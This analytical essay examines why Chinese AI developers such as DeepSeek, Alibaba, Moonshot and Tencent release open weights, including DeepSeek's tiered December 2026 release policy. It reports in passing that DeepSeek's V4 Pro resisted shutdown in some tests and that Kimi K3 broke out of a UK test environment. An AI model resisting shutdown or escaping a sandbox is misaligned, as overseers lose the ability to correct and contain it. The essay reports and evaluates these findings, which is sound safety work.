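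Chinese companies may have less choice than this suggests. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that US restrictions on advanced chips had pushed them away from the expensive American approach of scaling up closed systems, and towards efficient models that others could run and build on. This may explain why open models became so common in China, but it does not explain Alibaba's individual decisions, because the company faced chip restrictions when it closed Qwen3.7-Max in May, opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, and closed Qwen4-Max in November.

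The record is less informative about small models. Alibaba has published them in every generation, so there is no period without them to show how its cloud business would have fared. Perhaps it could not have stopped without losing developers to other free models. It also gives up little revenue by continuing. In early 2026 it charged only $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-Flash, a hosted model, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. Even without pressure from competitors, Alibaba might accept losing some of that revenue to keep developers using Qwen.

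Alibaba could withhold its own models, but it had little control over how capable a model the public could download. On an index of test results compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 in August, while Kimi K3, which was already published, scored 60. GLM-5.3 also scored 60 on 14 August. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed, the public would still have had a slightly better open model.

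Qwen3.8-27B, the small companion to Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, may have made more difference. It scored 52 on the same index and could run on a consumer machine, which neither Kimi K3 nor Qwen3.8-Max could do. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* judged it easily the most capable model that could run on such a machine. Had neither Qwen model been released, people who needed to run AI on their own laptops would probably have missed the 27B model more than the public would have missed the flagship.

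## DeepSeek: open release as policy, and its stated limits

Unlike Alibaba, which can hope that a free Qwen model will bring customers to its cloud, DeepSeek has no comparable cloud business. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded several years earlier. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models from the start. It posted its first written conditions for doing so in December 2026, in a document that apparently stayed on its website for less than a day.

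### Liang's reasons

Liang rarely talks to journalists. Most of what outsiders know about his motives comes from two long interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024.

In the first interview, before DeepSeek had released a model, he said the company planned to share most of its results publicly. He wanted even the maker of a small app to be able to use a large model cheaply, and didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. Venture capitalists he had talked to wanted a product and a way to cash out sooner than a company that put research first could offer. Because of High-Flyer, he could do without them. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

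In 2024 the interviewer asked Liang whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as some others had, and he said it would not. He thought that closed models gave a company only a short-lived advantage while the technology was changing so fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its staff and what they had learned, which others could not get by downloading its models. He also thought that engineers took pride in others building on their work, so publishing helped the company attract them. He described open source as more of a cultural act than a commercial one.

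Liang's point that advantages are short-lived is weaker than the claim that nobody can hold a capability back. A company with a six-month lead can still charge for exclusive access during that time, and OpenAI has built a large business on a series of such leads. Liang could afford to forgo that money. He told 36Kr that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the near term and that its problem was the American embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek didn't have to close its models because it had High-Flyer's backing, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to open them.

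A little-known company also had a lot to gain from the attention that open releases brought, so Liang's principles required little sacrifice in 2024. They would have required more after January 2025, when DeepSeek was suddenly famous and could have tried to sell a closed successor, but the company kept publishing.

The chip shortage may have made open release easier for DeepSeek, although Liang did not give it as a reason. In February 2025 DeepSeek briefly stopped customers from adding money to their API accounts because it was short of servers. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue when other hosts offer the same model. DeepSeek could still make money from the customers it did serve. In March 2025 it calculated that a day of running its models cost about $87,000 and would bring in $562,000 if it charged for every token at its full price for R1. Its actual revenue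 was much lower, partly because it charged nothing for its app.

### V3, R1 and V4

DeepSeek published V3, the model that made R1 possible, on 26 December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek released the weights under its own licence, which allowed commercial use with restrictions. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License* lists some of them, including bans on using the model to harm minors or to automate decisions that affect a person's legal rights. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions on their users.

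On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. By DeepSeek's own account, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it trained R1 on top of V3-Base, the version of V3 not yet trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, with none of V3's restrictions on use, and expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs. It moved V3 to the MIT licence with an update two months later.

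DeepSeek also released six smaller models with R1. It made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs, so it depended on those companies' releases for the versions that most people could run at home. DeepSeek was less open about its training data, and Stanford CRFM scored it zero on disclosing how it acquired that data.

R1 alarmed investors and led several of DeepSeek's rivals to reconsider their release policies. Much of the alarm came from the reported cost of training V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that the training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 processors, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

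The calculation is plausible for what it covers. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. But DeepSeek said in the same report that the cost figure covered only the official training run and excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the computers, which is far higher than the cost of renting them for two months. It doesn't cover R1 either, whose additional training DeepSeek later put at $294,000. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and if that is true, DeepSeek also saved some money by using work that OpenAI had paid for.

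So V3 cost DeepSeek much more than $5.6 million. A later developer might spend closer to that amount to build a similar model, because DeepSeek described its methods in detail and a competent team would not have to repeat all of the experiments.

DeepSeek's transparency page dates the V4 preview to 24 April 2026, according to Nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*. In August, DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, an improved version of the larger V4 model. It released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October. Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used V4.1 Flash-1017 more than any other model the following week. They ran about 33.6 trillion tokens through it, The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

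### What DeepSeek promised before December

DeepSeek made its first safety promises around the time it released V3. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The companies promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. The commitments closely resembled those Western companies had made in Seoul earlier that year.

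DeepSeek was slow to disclose test results. It reportedly assessed its models for severe risks in 2025 but did not publish the findings. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao suggested that Beijing's caution led companies to keep such information confidential.

In 2026 DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. According to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but it resisted being shut down in some tests. The August version was considerably safer than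 the April one, but Concordia warned that the improvement depended on safeguards inside the model, which a skilled attacker could get round.

### The policy of 3 December

A week after Concordia published its assessment, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. It says that it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. The summary covers four areas:

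- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones
- chemical and biological risks, including whether a model makes such weapons easier to develop, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large numbers of people or important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

For each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether they do can differ between a download and a hosted service, so DeepSeek assesses the two separately. It may approve a model for its website and API and still withhold the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) pointed out.

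Before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it tests the model with the filters on its servers switched off, because people who download the model don't get those filters, according to 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. This is a more realistic test of an open model than one run through the API, but it may still understate the risk, because a downloader can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, and 赵 describes only switching off the filters.

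DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available only through a controlled interface. A model's overall ranking doesn't count, so one that is mediocre at most things but very good at finding software flaws could face the strictest conditions.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
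|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without server-side filters, and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety, and committee approval |

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), at L2 DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages and prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is probably the best example of these.

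The red lines mark risks DeepSeek considers unacceptable. They come from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). For each one, DeepSeek examines the setting in which people would use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which capability would make it possible. DeepSeek acknowledges that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported.

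If a model fails, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek itself judges whether a model has failed. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin required at L3 only internally, and it does not seem to have said how large the margin must be.

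### Thresholds that move

DeepSeek sets a model's level by comparing it with other companies' models, so the level can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help with a cyberattack, and the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one scores 80 (these numbers are invented). A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be at L2, so the company would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before publishing the weights.

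Before the committee meets, a rival publishes a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model is now at L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary evaluation.

The threshold for L3 moves in the same way. A model that scores 82 starts at L3 but drops to L2 if an American company begins selling API access to a model that scores 90. DeepSeek would then no longer need to document a margin of safety, even though nobody can download the American model. This is hard to justify, because the American company can monitor its customers and cut them off.

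The open-weight threshold is easier to defend. If people can already download a more dangerous model, withholding a weaker one may prevent little harm, though this depends on how easily people can use the stronger model. A DeepSeek model small enough to run on a laptop could score slightly below a much larger model such as Qwen3.8-Max on a cyberattack test and still give the capability to many more people.

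The red lines don't fully solve this problem. Suppose a score of 68 crosses the line for cyberattacks. After the rival's release, a DeepSeek model that scores 69 is over the line but still at L1, where the policy does not call for a red-line analysis. DeepSeek might still catch the model, because 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates cover both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release. The marginal contribution is presumably the risk the release adds to what people can already download, and the cumulative contribution may be the combined effect of many small additions. If so, DeepSeek had considered the danger of creeping thresholds, but it is not clear that a high cumulative contribution would block a release.

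Since nobody can recall published weights, the open-weight threshold can only rise. Developers that follow rules like DeepSeek's would have to analyse the risks each time they raised it, but a developer without such rules could raise it for everyone with no analysis. One company's release would also make it easier for DeepSeek to approve its own, which weakens the assumption that developers decide independently.

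DeepSeek's existing models would probably have passed easily. According to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), Concordia rated V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested. V4 Pro would therefore have been at L1 in all five areas compared with the models available in November.

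### The missing document

On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from the transparency section of DeepSeek's website. It published screenshots of the page from both days and summarised the policy from a copy that social media users had saved. Exame's article, which appeared a few hours later, did not mention the removal. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained it or posted a replacement.

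The contents are still fairly well established. 程 and 赵 had reported on the document as DeepSeek posted it, and their accounts agree with 观察者网's on the four risk areas and the three levels. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) gives the same outline in English. The accounts differ slightly over testing without filters. 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* list it among the conditions for L2, while 赵, 观察者网 and TechNode report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. If it is required only at L2, an L1 model might be released without anyone having tested it in the form that downloaders would get.

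There is no good evidence for any of three possible explanations: DeepSeek may have posted a draft by mistake, it may have decided to reword the document after developers worried that the company was giving up open source, or an official may have objected. The document summarized an internal policy, so DeepSeek may still be following it. But the public can no longer hold DeepSeek to an official text, and the company could change its conditions without outsiders noticing.

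### A free choice, or pressure from Beijing?

The Chinese government probably did not direct DeepSeek's early releases. In 2023, when his company was obscure, Liang announced his plan to publish. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) says China's leaders seemed surprised by their developers' success with R1, which suggests they had not planned it.

Official encouragement came later, when President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China should encourage open source. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) observed that open weights had so far suited both the industry and the government, but that limits might now be necessary. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, noted that open releases had continued even though observers had been predicting a forced closure since R1. DeepSeek has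 therefore never had to defy the government to publish. It chose openness before Beijing had clearly endorsed it, but its later releases can't show what it would do if Beijing objected.

The government may have had more influence on the limits. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which warned that the most powerful models might bypass safeguards and resist shutdown. A month later China proposed export restrictions on some advanced models. Actualno called DeepSeek's policy a direct result of China's changed attitude to AI risk, but cited nobody at DeepSeek who said so. The ethics committee looks partly like ordinary compliance, since China's rules on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require such committees to have at least seven members. DeepSeek has also published safety information at a politically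 convenient time before. Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that an earlier disclosure came as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry.

DeepSeek also faced pressure from abroad. In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). A published safety policy was unlikely to reverse the order, but it might have reassured private customers.

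Other Chinese companies took different precautions around the same time. Z.ai worked with Concordia on a risk framework in September. Tencent had two safety companies assess its Hy4 model in November before it published the weights. Alibaba removed some training data that could help with cyberattacks and kept Qwen4-Max closed. If Beijing had issued a single instruction about weights, these companies would probably have behaved more alike. They could still have been responding to the same official signals or to one another.

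Nobody describing DeepSeek's policy has reported that it gives the government a say in whether to publish. DeepSeek wrote that the question is "rarely whether we should release, but through which channel and under which conditions", as Exame translates it. In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek would not close its models. By December 2026 the company was describing a model it would sell but not publish, so it evidently thought it had a workable alternative to open release. It probably made openness its default for the reasons Liang gave, and added limits partly because officials, customers and other developers had become more worried about risk.

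DeepSeek may also have had a commercial reason for keeping L3 models closed. It could still earn money from them through its API, and Inc. Russia noted that corporate customers might become more dependent on that service. DeepSeek promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, summarizing the test results and giving its reasons for the release. The card would not necessarily show outsiders how DeepSeek had judged the margin of safety.

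DeepSeek has not announced that it is withholding any particular model under the policy. The L3 rule does not require DeepSeek to give anything up until it has a model at the frontier in one of the four areas, and Concordia's results suggest that V4 Pro had not reached that level. When DeepSeek builds such a model, it will have to choose between publishing the weights and keeping the first clear lead it could charge for. If it withholds the weights, citing safety, and sells access through its API, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is applying its policy or following Alibaba's example.

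## Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Baidu: whether competition forces release

A hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek's models when the company began giving them away. Most of its Chinese competitors had outside investors or shareholders who expected a return, yet several of them also published weights. One explanation is that they were forced to, because once one developer gives away a strong model, nobody can charge much for a similar one.

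Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, make a strong version of the claim that competition forces release. They describe a price war among hundreds of well-funded competitors that drives prices to zero and makes open release "the default equilibrium for survival". They also write that smaller start-ups often tried to charge for access before they had to adapt. If this is right, closed developers in China should have opened their models soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and any that stayed closed should have suffered.

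### What a free rival changes

Suppose a company makes a gross profit of $100 million a year by selling access to a closed model. If it published the weights, it would lose $40 million of that profit to other hosts but gain $15 million from new customers who noticed the release. It would be $25 million worse off, so it keeps the model closed.

Then a rival gives away a comparable model, and the company's profit falls to $25 million. Publishing would now cost it 40 per cent of that, or $10 million. If the release would still bring in $15 million, the company would be $5 million better off publishing.

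In this invented case, competition changes the company's best choice, but the company could still keep its weights private and make $25 million. The example may also overstate the benefit of releasing weights, because the second free model usually gets less attention than the first. If the release brought in only $8 million of new business, the company would do better to keep its weights private even after its rival's release.

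The pressure should therefore be weakest on companies whose models are clearly better than the free ones, or whose customers have some other reason to stay.

### Baidu opened and ByteDance didn't

Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, had been one of the country's most prominent advocates of closed models, and in 2024 he predicted that open ones would fall further behind. In February 2025, about four weeks after R1's release, he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open-sourcing the best models could help adoption. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) calls the change a U-turn and cites it as an example of the competitive pressure that successful open models create.

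The dates support them, but Li was talking about adoption, and Baidu's survival didn't depend on selling access to Ernie. Baidu also went back to a closed model for its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, which it launched in November 2025. There were more good free models by then than in June, so if Baidu had been unable to stay closed in June, it should have found it even harder in November.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced the same free rivals as Baidu, under the same government and American chip restrictions. It published some models, including the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS in August 2025, but kept its main Doubao models closed. Its Doubao app nevertheless became one of the most popular AI assistants in China.

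This is fairly good evidence that a large Chinese company could keep its best model private and do well. But ByteDance was ahead with consumers and could promote Doubao to the enormous audience of its other apps, while Baidu's assistant had been losing ground. Baidu had more to gain from a release that made developers look at Ernie again. The comparison fits the more modest claim that competition pushes companies towards publishing their models when they are behind.

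### Moonshot's change of mind

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI in Beijing, argued before his company published Kimi that closed models would end up better because they attracted more talent and money. In the March 2024 interview, quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, he said that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it would "very likely be irrational". He thought laggards might do it to stir things up, since a model that trailed the field had little value anyway.

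In July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. A month later an interviewer asked Yang whether openness was a belief or a market manoeuvre, and he said it was a mix. He didn't think publishing the weights helped Moonshot improve its base model, which is close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg told investors about Llama. Yang expected the release to bring customers. For example, a start-up could train an AI agent for legal work on top of K2 and give it specialised tools.

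By Yang's earlier reasoning, Moonshot published K2 because it was behind. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, fits that reasoning less well. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as the company's most capable so far. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but lost to Claude Fable 5. Moonshot was still behind if one counts the closed American models. But it published K3's weights 11 days after launching it, even though no free model was as good and it could have charged for exclusive access.

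Moonshot became stricter about who could use the weights for free. K2's licence had required only that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that Moonshot may have been worried about American companies using Chinese models without saying so.

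K3's licence also requires anyone who resells the model as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3, and several hosts offered K3 anyway. If competition were steadily driving the value of access to zero, Moonshot should have had to loosen its terms.

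Moonshot has built a business while publishing its best models. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that the company passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August 2026, aimed for $2 billion by the end of the year, and had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion. We can't tell from these figures whether Moonshot would have earned more by keeping K3 closed. Competition clearly affected its prices. In October, after models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards, Moonshot charged a third less for K3's successor than it had for K3.

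### What the prospectuses add

Releasing model weights may have cost Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax little, judging by the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned about 85 per cent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines and only about 15 per cent from cloud access. MiniMax earned roughly 70 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from its own products, such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

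A bank that downloads one of Zhipu's models for free may still pay Zhipu to install it, adapt it to the bank's records and fix it when something goes wrong. Users of MiniMax's Talkie app have no use for model weights. Both companies therefore had less to lose from publishing their weights than a company that relied on API fees.

Both also had losses far larger than their revenue. Zhipu's loss in the first half of 2025 was more than ten times its revenue, so investors were paying for most of its work. For a company about to sell shares, the attention from a well-received open model could easily be worth more than some lost API sales. This is an inference from the accounts, and Zhipu may have had other reasons for releasing open models.

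In the spring of 2026, after going public, Zhipu kept some of its new models closed. Observers wondered, as they did about Alibaba, whether it was giving up open source to make money. But in August it released GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models at the time, and MiniMax announced a new open release the same month. Zhipu evidently thought it could sell some closed models in a market full of free ones, and it returned to open releases without any obvious change in the number of free rivals.

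### OpenAI's smaller answer

OpenAI also faced competition from open models. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue wasn't its highest priority.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, and kept the weights private. OpenAI responded to competition from free models by releasing free models of its own while continuing to charge for its best one.

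OpenAI had planned to publish its open-weight model in mid-July, but on 11 July, the day Moonshot released K2, Altman announced a delay for more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had mixed results. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 ranking, based on users' votes, in which 22 open releases from five Chinese laboratories were ahead of it. On the Artificial Analysis index, whose scores appear in the same table, only three of the listed open models were ahead of it. OpenAI had published a capable model that many voters didn't much like, but its main business didn't depend on the model's popularity.

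### What followers hope to gain

Followers have several reasons to release their weights that have little to do with a price war. Chinese developers probably gain most from this among foreign customers. A European company may not want to send its documents to a server in Beijing, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of the OpenRouter marketplace in which open Chinese models' share of usage rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share among large companies is probably smaller.

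Open weights solve only part of the trust problem. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose training they can't fully examine. A company that disconnects a model from the internet can be fairly sure it isn't sending data anywhere, but still doesn't know what the developer trained it to do.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that people at Chinese laboratories also see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Customers who only want to run K3 have little need for training software, so Moonshot presumably published it for other researchers, some of whom it might like to hire.

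Moonshot's decision to release its software lets rivals use it too, but Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, thinks sharing makes sense for companies that are behind. He estimated that Chinese developers were six to nine months behind the Americans and said, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." He compared them to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's public releases.

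Tencent gives a simpler reason in *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for an early version of its Hy4 model. The developers write that they would "rather ship early and hear what breaks", and they credit this approach with making the previous model much better. Feedback is a good reason to release a model early, but a company can also get it from app users, so it is a reason to publish the weights only if people who download them find problems that app users would miss.

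The chip shortage is a more contested reason for release. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company like Moonshot use the hardware that other hosts have already bought. He thought chip restrictions made openness more attractive to Chinese developers but didn't fully explain it.

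Kotasthane and colleagues disagree that the shortage matters much. They point to reports of unused AI computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers. They also argue that if scarcity were the main cause, companies with plenty of chips would keep their models closed and companies without them would publish theirs. They see the opposite, since Alibaba has the largest cloud in China and publishes the most models.

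Flagship releases fit the scarcity explanation more closely than the number of models each company has published, which is misleading here. Alibaba and ByteDance both have plenty of computing power. Alibaba has published many models but usually kept its largest one closed, and ByteDance has kept its main models closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less computing power and have published their best models. Tencent is an exception, since it has plenty of computing power and published its flagship in November 2026. Other companies can have unused capacity while Moonshot is short of it, and publishing the weights is one way to let them run Moonshot's models on that capacity.

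This helps explain the K3 licence. Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants the model, so it lets outside hosts serve some of them and requires the larger hosts to negotiate. Suppose Moonshot can serve 100,000 customers and 250,000 want the model. With closed weights, 150,000 have to wait or go elsewhere. If hosts serve those 150,000 and pay Moonshot even a small fee for each, Moonshot earns something from customers it would otherwise have lost. But it also risks losing some of the 100,000 to the hosts, particularly once it has bought more chips.

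These are all commercial reasons. A free rival may reduce what customers will pay for a closed model, but the developer can still run the model and keep its weights private. Moonshot could have dealt with its chip shortage by raising prices or keeping a waiting list. It might have grown more slowly and displeased its investors, but it would still have been in the AI business.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

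In October and November 2026, Moonshot and Tencent each launched a new flagship model and published its weights. At the time, Alibaba was keeping Qwen4-Max closed.

| Model | First offered | Weights published | Days between | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 | Moonshot's own |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 | Moonshot's own |
| Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 16 | Apache 2.0 |

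In all three cases the developer offered the model for a week or two before anyone could download it. Moonshot kept its conditions for K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement, and very large products have to display the model's name.

Tencent asked for much less. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that the licence permits commercial use and modification. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. At launch, Tencent said it planned to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days" as part of its commitment to responsible open-source development (Tencent, 2026). Two Chinese companies with much the same rivals therefore chose quite different terms for their best models in the same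 month.

Both developers deliberately made their models worse at attacking computer systems. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and simulated training tasks. Mint reported that the company didn't want to push the offensive cyber abilities of an open-weight model to their "absolute limits". Moonshot had some reason for concern after K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Ding and Anderson write that K3 didn't try to attack other organisations' websites, but researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls.

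On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the problems, while a similar version without the restrictions solved 90.5 per cent. The restricted model failed twice as often, but it still solved about nine problems for every ten that the unrestricted version solved. The restrictions may not slow a patient attacker very much, because someone planning an attack can usually try more than once. A skilled downloader could also train the model on some of the missing material.

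IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reported that Tencent, by contrast, excluded training data on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking into systems, but kept data it considered defensive, such as repairing flaws and writing proofs of concept. A proof of concept is a small program that shows a flaw is real. Defenders need them to decide what to fix first, but attackers can use them as a starting point, so the two kinds of training data aren't clearly distinct. Two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, found no marked offensive risk in the finished model.

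Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent published Hy4 a couple of weeks later, so he presumably thought Hy4 hadn't reached that level, or that the missing data made enough of a difference.

Moonshot's and Tencent's reductions in cyberattack capability are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the competition argument, that rivals left them no room to give up any capability for the sake of caution. But the reductions probably lost them few sales, because most customers don't buy a model to attack other people's computers. The companies would have found it much harder to make their models worse at writing software.

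### The unilateralist's curse

Competition didn't force Baidu, Moonshot or Tencent to publish their models. But if any one of them had decided not to, the public might still have received a strong open model, because so many other developers could have released one. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in 2025.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general problem of this kind in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everybody, and each does it only if they judge it good on the whole, but they sometimes judge wrongly. Since one person is enough, the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, and that person is quite likely to be mistaken. The group therefore acts more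 often than it should, and adding more people makes this worse.

Suppose eight developers have comparable models that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83 per cent.

Suppose six of the eight developers accept a common rule that keeps such models closed. Only two can still publish, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8^2, or 36 per cent. If a third developer stays outside the rule, the chance rises to 49 per cent. A rule that most developers accept can therefore help a good deal, but each developer left outside it makes release much more likely.

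The six could agree to publish only if at least four of them were in favour, rather than agree to a complete ban. If each still had a 20 per cent chance of error, four or more would be wrong together only about 1.7 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a release would be 37 per cent, barely higher than under a ban, and the six could still publish a model that most of them thought was safe.

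Pooling judgements would work better still if all eight took part. Suppose each developer estimates how good or bad a release would be, with errors that follow a bell curve. If they acted on the average of the eight estimates, they would wrongly publish less than 1 per cent of the time, because most of the errors would cancel out. In a similar spirit, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a person in such a position give weight to what the others have decided and be reluctant to act alone.

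This arithmetic doesn't show that publishing is harmful. If the release would do more good than harm, 83 per cent is a reassuring number and the common rule does damage. The curse also concerns people who disagree in good faith about what is best for everybody, whereas a developer that publishes to win customers or impress investors may understand the risks well. Sharing its estimates with rivals wouldn't change its reasons for publishing, so restraining it would take a rule with a penalty. Competition law might also make it risky for rivals to agree on what to withhold.

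### Why the eight decisions aren't independent

The 83 per cent figure depends on each developer deciding separately, but these companies didn't. They read the same news, and the Chinese ones answer to the same government. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all launched models with reduced offensive cyber abilities within about four weeks, shortly after Beijing proposed export restrictions on some AI technology.

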